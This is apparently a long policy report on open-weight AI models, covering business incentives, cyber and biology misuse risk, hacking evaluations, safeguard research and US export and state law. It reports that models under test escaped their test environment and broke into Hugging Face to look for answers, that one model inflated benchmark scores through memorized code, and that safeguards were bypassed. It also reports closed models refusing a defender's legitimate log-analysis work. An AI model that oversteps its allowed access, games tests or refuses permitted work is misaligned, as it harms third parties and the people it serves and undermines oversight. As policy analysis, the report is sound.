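Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014 and paid for most of its early work. Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models, along with intermediate versions of the models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by Ai2 to build open models for science. Ai2 doesn't need to protect sales, and its conduct matches the reasons it gives more closely than any company's does. OLMo is valuable for research, but grants of this size can't pay for a model that competes with Claude or Kimi.

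Reflection AI has much larger ambitions. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024. By April 2026 it was valued at $25 billion, with Nvidia among its investors. It has signed computing deals worth $1 billion with the cloud company Nebius and $6.3 billion with SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in early 2026. Together the deals are worth about 48 times the grants to Ai2's project.

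Reflection released the weights of its first model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. Beam has 501 billion weights and performed about as well in Reflection's own tests as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from July that its developer had already replaced. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) explains that the company hopes to compete on cost, so it trained Beam to finish each task in fewer tokens. Reflection says Beam is three to four times as efficient as other Western open models. The savings could attract customers with large amounts of routine work, provided that Beam's answers are correct.

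Laskin argues that "the only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). On its website, Reflection also argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their weaknesses. However, Laskin said in 2025 that the company would publish weights but keep most of its data and training methods private. Reflection plans to earn money from large businesses and governments that want help with a model they control. In May 2026 it agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy and the Department of War. Those customers may well pay for support and security, but Reflection will need a great many of them to cover more than $7 billion of computing.

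Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, sells a service for fine-tuning models, and every open model it publishes gives customers another model to fine-tune. It released its first open model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling 2 Small scored 51.3% on AI SWE, second to Ergo among American open-weight models and ahead of Meta, a much richer company.

Reflection and Ai2 both depend partly on Nvidia, which wants people to run more models on its chips. Nvidia's support could continue for years, because it can profit from an open model even if the model's developer never does. But a developer without its own profits would be in trouble if Nvidia's sales fell or Nvidia changed its strategy.

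### What predicts openness?

A company's business model is the best single guide to whether it can afford to publish its models. Anthropic sells access to its models and publishes none of them, while Nvidia sells chips and publishes many models. But the business model doesn't explain changes over time. Amazon was already selling cloud computing when it kept Nova closed, and Meta made its money from advertising the whole time it moved from open to closed and partly back. Microsoft and Amazon have similar cloud businesses, yet only Amazon has published a model as large as Ergo.

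Distance from the frontier explains more of the timing, and also which model a company publishes. Google publishes Gemma but keeps Gemini closed, Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 once it had Muse Wonder, and xAI waited until Grok 2.5 was old. Amazon published Ergo, its best model, on the day it launched, but Ergo was well behind the best closed models and would have been hard to sell at their prices. The nearest exception is Llama 3.1, which was Meta's best model and close to the frontier in July 2024. Meta had no API business to protect at the time, so this case also fits if we account for its business model. As Nova shows, a company that is behind also needs something to gain from publishing. By late 2026, demand for an alternative to Chinese models had given Amazon, Meta and Reflection a common reason to publish.

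Beliefs about risk predict release decisions least well among the large companies, mainly because those beliefs rarely conflict with profit. Anthropic's beliefs have been consistent, but they have always favored the policy that earns it the most money. Meta's have changed with its business prospects. The evidence that beliefs influence these decisions would be stronger if a company acted against its financial interests, for example if Amazon withheld a profitable successor to Ergo because it was too dangerous.

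Reflection could provide a test in the other direction if one of its later models catches up with Claude. It has always described openness as its purpose, and it gives up little by publishing a model as far behind as Beam. With a model as good as Claude, it could charge high prices for access, and investors who have paid for billions of dollars' worth of computing would probably want it to.

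## Do open weights add to the danger of misuse?

Companies that publish weights and companies that don't each argue that their own policy is safer. The July 2026 industry letter said that many outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. It warned that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In Anthropic's reply, Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

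Anyone with a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it. People disagree about how much an attacker gains from this and whether defenders gain more.

### What a release adds, step by step

The marginal risk of a new open model is the risk it adds beyond that of the tools already available. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital's network can already get free hacking tools, stolen passwords, older open models, and closed models, though the closed models may refuse to help. If an older open model could have carried out the same break-in, releasing the new one adds little risk, even if its test results look alarming.

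The new model might manage attacks that the older ones couldn't, or the same attacks for less money. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a full-length run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. A criminal who runs the new model privately also has no account that a developer could suspend.

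Defenders get the model too. The hospital's software suppliers can use it to find and fix flaws, and each fix protects every customer who installs it.

How long attackers have an advantage depends on how quickly flaws are found and fixed. Suppose a closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in January, and an open model can do the same in May. If suppliers use the closed model to find the flaws and the hospital installs the fixes by March, attackers can't use the open model to exploit them. But if the fix for an old scanner arrives only in December, the scanner is exposed for seven months. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A supplier who can't get access to the closed model can make little use of that time.

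Anthropic tried to use this head start. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave access only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), but fixes still had to be written and installed.

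### How far behind are open models at hacking?

AISI estimated the lag by finding closed models that performed about as well as each open one, then comparing release dates. It gave the models 70 short tasks, suited to people ranging from technically minded beginners to experts with over ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older.

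The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network result less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

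The lag is different for general ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 at hacking. That put it about six months behind overall but only about four at hacking, the ability an attacker would most want.

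A few months can still make a large difference. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due to be released. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

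The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Their simulated network is easier to attack than a real one in several respects: nobody defends it, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and the designers made sure that a route to the end existed.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview explains that finding a flaw in software is a different skill from building an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic's researchers were most concerned about the model's ability to build exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured didn't predict whether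 open models would repeat that jump in ability.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close the following month. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company announced it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and work on safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

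In Anthropic's own tests, published at the end of September, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the protected Claude models they tested. In November two Republican committee chairmen cited the comparison with Mythos Preview in the foreword to a report to Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee, which produced the report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, noted that Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

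Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so outside evidence is important. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

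Scores on ExploitBench are consistent with this. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and awards points for how powerful an attack the model can build from each. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the scores for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's later Mythos 5.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
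| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% and 24%, in two tests | CAISI; UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | eWeek |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | eWeek |

The test conditions may have differed, so the three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview means little. The rise from 32% to 54% is harder to dismiss. Someone who wanted a capable, unmonitored hacking model in early August could use Kimi K3, and a month later they could use GLM-5.3, which was much better. By this measure, GLM-5.3 added considerable marginal risk, while a later open model that only matched it would add far less.

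GLM-5.3 is weaker at whole attacks than at single exploits. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, based partly on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, coordinate several machines and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

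Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of these scores. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what someone has changed, but this won't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem casts more doubt on how well any of these models would do against real software than on how they compare.

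### Why biology is different

Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. By contrast, a software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers over the internet.

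Exposure to a pathogen could last much longer than in the hospital example. If a countermeasure takes two years, a four-month head start leaves 20 months of exposure. Defenders may not be able to use the head start, because they would have to know which virus to prepare for. Each software fix makes a hacking model less useful against updated software, but instructions for making a pathogen stay useful until people have protection against it.

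The best counterargument is that making a biological weapon takes more than information. Someone has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check for suspicious orders. OpenAI's tests before the release of gpt-oss partly support this, since even the version it had trained for biology was worse than experts at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. But gpt-oss came out in August 2025, and open models have improved greatly since.

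There is little newer evidence on biology. In its July 2026 tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, and a detailed wrong answer could waste an attacker's time. To estimate the marginal risk, a tester would have to measure how much more a modified model helps a novice with practical work than the open models and search engines the novice already has.

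This uncertainty should count for more in biology than in hacking. If a government underestimates an open model's hacking ability, it will probably see a rise in attacks and can respond. In biology, the first clear evidence could be an epidemic. Requiring demonstrated harm before restricting a model is reasonable if the model is good at hacking, but much less reasonable if it performs well in a serious test of weapons-related biology.

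### Attacks in which open models took part

The most serious known case is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the break-ins exposed the names, incomes, borrowing histories and other personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. President Lee Jae Myung said people could now use AI to hack easily without specialised skills.

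The security company CrowdStrike investigated the attacks on South Korean banks and suspected one hacker, apparently a Chinese speaker, whom it could not identify (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The hacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automatically searches networks for weaknesses. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists two open models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and one closed model, xAI's Grok 4.6. The hacker did some of the work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) says the hacker used Claude, but people can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so using the tool doesn't prove that a Claude model helped.

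It is hard to say how much of the harm the open weights caused. The hacker mixed open and closed models and might have succeeded with either kind alone. DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access to their models through their own APIs. If the hacker used those, publishing the weights made no direct difference, and the companies could in principle have noticed the attack.

Other evidence shows more interest in misuse than actual damage. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. PromptLock, the ransomware built on gpt-oss, was a university experiment.

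A short list of confirmed cases is weak evidence that criminals rarely use open models. OpenAI or Anthropic can catch customers misusing a closed model and announce it. Nobody can do this for a model on a criminal's own computer, so investigators have to find traces after an attack. Comparing known cases for open and closed models would make open ones look safer than they are.

### Closed models do harm too

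Access controls did not stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent the attack, but because it controlled the model, it was able to detect the campaign, ban the accounts and warn victims.

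In July 2026 closed models caused a breach that no person had intended. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The models found a vulnerability in their closed test environment, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Keeping the weights private did not prevent this breach, because it began in OpenAI's own tests.

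Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI and stopped it. Its staff then wanted to analyse the logs with a language model, which meant giving it large numbers of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face said in a statement quoted by ITPro that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines.

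This is the best example of the defenders' case. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 had refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. That is worrying if the user is a criminal, but Hugging Face needed a model that would handle this kind of material. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said afterwards that AI safety required "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in this view because it depends on people sharing models, but the refusals were still a practical problem.

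Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do. These programmes are most useful to organisations that apply before an attack. A small company may not know that it needs approval until intruders are in its network, whereas an open model is available immediately.

Yet Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which was far worse than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. The case supports keeping good open models available to defenders, but it doesn't show that they need the weights of every stronger model. Defenders made some of their largest reported gains without published weights. Project Glasswing's participants used a closed model, and Z.ai announced 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on the day it introduced GLM-5.3, about two weeks before the weights were due. Developers can use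 a model to find flaws before deciding whether to publish its weights.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

After an open model is released, any protection it keeps has to be in the weights. Researchers have tried three main ways to make that protection last.

One safeguard is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training could withstand, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

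But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that a search tool supplied, so filtering doesn't protect against misuse if the model can look up the missing facts and reason about them. OpenAI also cut back the biology-related training text for gpt-oss, with little effect on the model's ability.

Filtering is even less suitable for preventing hacking. Finding and repairing a security flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, and removing that knowledge would make a model worse at ordinary programming. Harmful knowledge is probably easier to separate from useful knowledge in biology, since few users need to know in detail how to make a virus more dangerous.

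A second approach is modular training, which tries to confine knowledge of a subject to a particular group of weights. The developer can delete that group before publishing the model and keep the complete version for approved users. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as much further training as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from a finished model. Their technique also worked better than filtering when some of the training text was mislabelled, which is inevitable with trillions of tokens. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have done more recent work on modular training, which Amodei has called promising. However, Wikipedia's biology articles are only a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and a model with the module removed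 could still look information up.

The third is tamper resistance, in which the developer simulates attacks on the safeguards during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported encouraging results in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then retested methods of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes in how they ran the test could make the protection fail. Someone who has the weights can also spend years trying attacks that the developer did not anticipate.

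Even a method that worked would protect only future releases. Nobody can add it to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

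## What do American law and federal policy say about publishing weights?

As of early December 2026, an American company needs no licence or federal permission to publish the weights of a model it has trained, and no federal law requires it to test the model first. The main special duties come from state laws in California and, from 1 January 2027, New York. These apply only to developers of very large models, who must publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. Developers do not need either state's approval to release a model. Ordinary laws, such as those on copyright and negligence, apply as they do to other products.

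Developers are free to publish weights mostly because no rule forbids it, so this freedom is less secure than it sounds. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two closed models off the market almost overnight by sending their developer a letter. It is unclear whether Commerce could use the same power to stop a company from publishing weights.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not forbid companies to publish these models, but it told the Commerce Department to study published weights. The administration thought publishing weights could help innovation but would also let users remove safeguards.

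gpt-oss-120b would have been far below the threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which can each perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Even at full speed, the whole run would come to 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, a thirteenth of the threshold.

NTIA delivered Commerce's study in July 2024. The study advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but not to rule out restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about what open models could do, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if the risks became large enough.

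NTIA also considered foreign policy. It worried that countries subject to American chip controls could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities. But publishing weights could also strengthen cooperation with allies and build relationships with developing countries.

Monitoring is a sensible response to uncertain evidence, but President Trump ended the reporting duty that would have supplied much of the evidence when he revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. CAISI has since done some monitoring, including tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The government has followed NTIA's advice not to restrict open weights, but it has done less to follow the advice to prepare for restricting them. It has not announced a level of danger at which it would try to stop an American release.

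### The export rule that exempted published weights

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly controlled exports of advanced chips. The rule also added model weights to the list of items that need an export licence, under the code 4E091. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the requirement covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including some weights produced abroad with American chip technology. In the *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted help training such a model.

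The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed weights no more powerful than the best open ones, since a foreign buyer could download an equivalent. As a result, a company might need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but could post the same weights online for everyone without one.

This was defensible because governments can't contain weights after publication, and because the most capable models were closed, so the rule covered the ones that mattered most. The defence has weakened as open models have improved. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind the leading American models at hacking.

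The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025 Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded in May 2026 that the press release was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the original rule was still legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue export violations.

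Commerce removed most of this uncertainty on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed code 4E091. Developers of open-weight models gained little directly, since the code had never covered published weights. But to control weights in future, Commerce will have to write a new rule or send letters to individual companies. The November rule focuses on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

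### What the AI Action Plan achieved

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA by promoting open models, though it left the decision to publish with the developer. It argued that open models help start-ups and organisations with sensitive data, and that they could become global standards, so the United States should want the leading ones to be American.

The plan proposed making computing power easier to buy, partly through a financial market in which customers could contract for it in advance. It also called for NTIA to help small businesses adopt open models, and for a permanent version of the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data.

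The plan's clearest results were in research. The National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for Ai2's open models about three weeks after the plan came out, so they must have started work on it earlier. The foundation also began looking for an organisation to run the research resource. These measures help universities more than companies. The $152 million is equal to about 2% of the value of Reflection's computing deals.

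For large developers, the plan mattered mainly as a political signal, since it is not a law and gives nobody a right to publish weights. OpenAI could present gpt-oss as support for national policy, and other companies had reason to expect the government to welcome similar releases.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory letter

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a classified process for identifying models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers of these models could voluntarily give the government early access, and trusted partners could then use the models to strengthen their defences. The order also directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

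The administration promised that nothing in the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for the "development, publication, release or distribution of AI models". This mattered to open-weight developers because "publication" plainly includes open weights. But the promise only limits what officials can do under that order. Commerce kept the powers Congress gave it in other laws, and relied on them ten days later.

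On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce fairly regularly sends such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. This letter was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

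Researchers, reportedly at Amazon, had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the hacking abilities of the underlying Mythos model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other models had similar flaws.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, citing "significant progress" in its work with the government, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security problems, work on standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable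 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Commerce withdrew the requirement without conceding that it lacked the authority to impose it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could therefore send another letter just as suddenly.

An open-weight developer could not have accepted all of these terms. It could help write standards, but it can't report misuse it can't see or limit a published model to approved organisations.

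### The August framework

The administration previewed its review framework to AI companies on 4 August. The framework exempts open-weight models from American companies, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Developers of closed models can voluntarily submit them for government review under agreed security terms.

The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released". The review takes place before release, so this statement does not rule out restrictions at that stage. Mitchell reported that officials also told companies they might include open models later.

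Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of Chinese competition. Heavy lobbying also preceded the preview. Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump, Lutnick and the Treasury secretary the week before, though the timing alone doesn't prove the meetings affected the framework.

An August article in Tech Policy Press agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The argument is persuasive, especially for a review before release. Nobody can take back weights once they are published, so the government would have to find any serious problem before then, yet the framework provides early review only for closed models.

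An early review would also be practical for open models. An American developer could delay publication for testing, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and give selected defenders access in the meantime.

The best argument for the exemption is that voluntary reviews can become hard to refuse. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how another AI developer limited its new models to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. A start-up with few lawyers might find such a request difficult to resist. The secrecy makes this worse, since a developer can't easily prepare for standards it hasn't seen. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Publishing the procedure would make it easier to include open models fairly.

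Officials have also reportedly considered making it easier to release American open models that are no more capable than the leading Chinese ones. The reasoning resembles that behind the Diffusion Rule's exemption for closed weights no better than the best open ones. If anyone can already download GLM-5.3, an American model with the same abilities adds little risk, and blocking its release would mainly hurt its developer.

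Deciding what counts as the same level is difficult. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but was much weaker than the best American models at carrying out whole attacks. An American model could match GLM-5.3 on average and still be more dangerous in biology. The limit would also rise with each stronger Chinese release, even if the total risk had become unacceptable. American developers don't currently need permission, so the government has little to ease. The idea would be most useful as a safe harbour, a promise that Commerce won't send an is-informed letter about a model below the limit.

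### Could Commerce stop a company from publishing weights?

Export rules cover goods, software and technology, but generally don't cover information that is already public. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, software or technology counts as published if its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the exemption reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information.

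gpt-oss fits the exemption easily, because its Apache licence lets people pass the weights on. A developer that limits redistribution would have a weaker claim. Restrictions on commercial use alone might not matter, but a company that wants to rely on the exemption has a reason to keep its licence simple.

The Anthropic letter raised the separate question of whether using a model through an API is an export at all, since the user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown notes that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. That is probably not enough, according to Harvard Law Review, because export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as a release of it.

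Publishing weights would remove that problem for Commerce, since the recipient gets the model itself. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is "probably a technology release". A counterargument is that the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code but not object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can't easily read. Weights are similarly hard to read. But developers can fine-tune them and build new models from them, which makes them more useful than ordinary object code.

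Commerce would therefore have a better argument that it was regulating an export, but it would still face the exemption for published information. The outcome could depend on timing. Suppose a start-up has trained a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 and plans to publish the weights on Friday. If Commerce finds out on Wednesday, it could send a letter requiring a licence to give the weights to any foreign person. Uploading them to a public website would make them available to foreign persons, so Commerce would probably call the upload an export.

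The start-up could answer that the regulations exempt published information and don't require permission to publish it. It could add that Commerce wrote explicit exceptions for the published material it wanted to keep controlling. These cover certain encryption software and files that let a machine such as a 3D printer make key parts of a gun, but not model weights.

If Commerce finds out on Saturday, after the weights are published, it is almost certainly too late to control them, because published weights fall outside the regulations and people abroad already have copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For American weights, the obvious chokepoint is the period before release. Commerce would then have to act on a prediction of harm, whereas it could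 restrict Anthropic's models after launch, when researchers had already found the flaw.

A Tech Policy Press article about the Mythos letter notes the irony that open-weight models have escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them after publication. If the law develops this way, the government could have more power over a closed model with imperfect safeguards than over an equally capable open model with none. A developer might publish its weights early to avoid a restriction, though one that sells API access would lose revenue.

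A letter that prevented publication would also raise a constitutional question, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case, since nobody writes them by hand or reads them to learn what the author thinks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. This would be prudent, because if officials had to decide quickly and defend a refusal in court, a developer would at least know how long a delay could last.

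The government could not easily use the Treasury's sanctions powers to avoid this problem. Harvard Law Review points out that the main sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, already makes that argument in a lawsuit over the Anthropic letter. It also argues that Commerce exceeded the authority Congress gave it. The case concerns access to a closed model, so a ruling would not necessarily settle whether a company may publish weights.

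On balance, the existing rules favour a developer that wants to publish, but few companies would want to rely on them in a dispute with the government. Anthropic disabled its models despite disagreeing with the letter, and Reflection, which supplies federal departments, would have even more reason to cooperate. The threat of a letter may persuade companies with exceptionally capable models to consult the government before publishing, even though no rule requires it.

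### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
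| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Main public duty | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

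Neither state exempts open-weight models. In California, a large developer must explain in a framework how it assesses catastrophic risks, such as a model giving serious help with a biological weapon, and must follow that framework. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Smaller developers of covered models must publish a more basic report. Developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, so the law allows for the release of some weights.

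These duties are manageable for open-weight developers because they mostly apply at or before release. Reporting incidents is harder for these developers because they may learn about an attack from the news, whereas a company with a closed model may see it in its logs.

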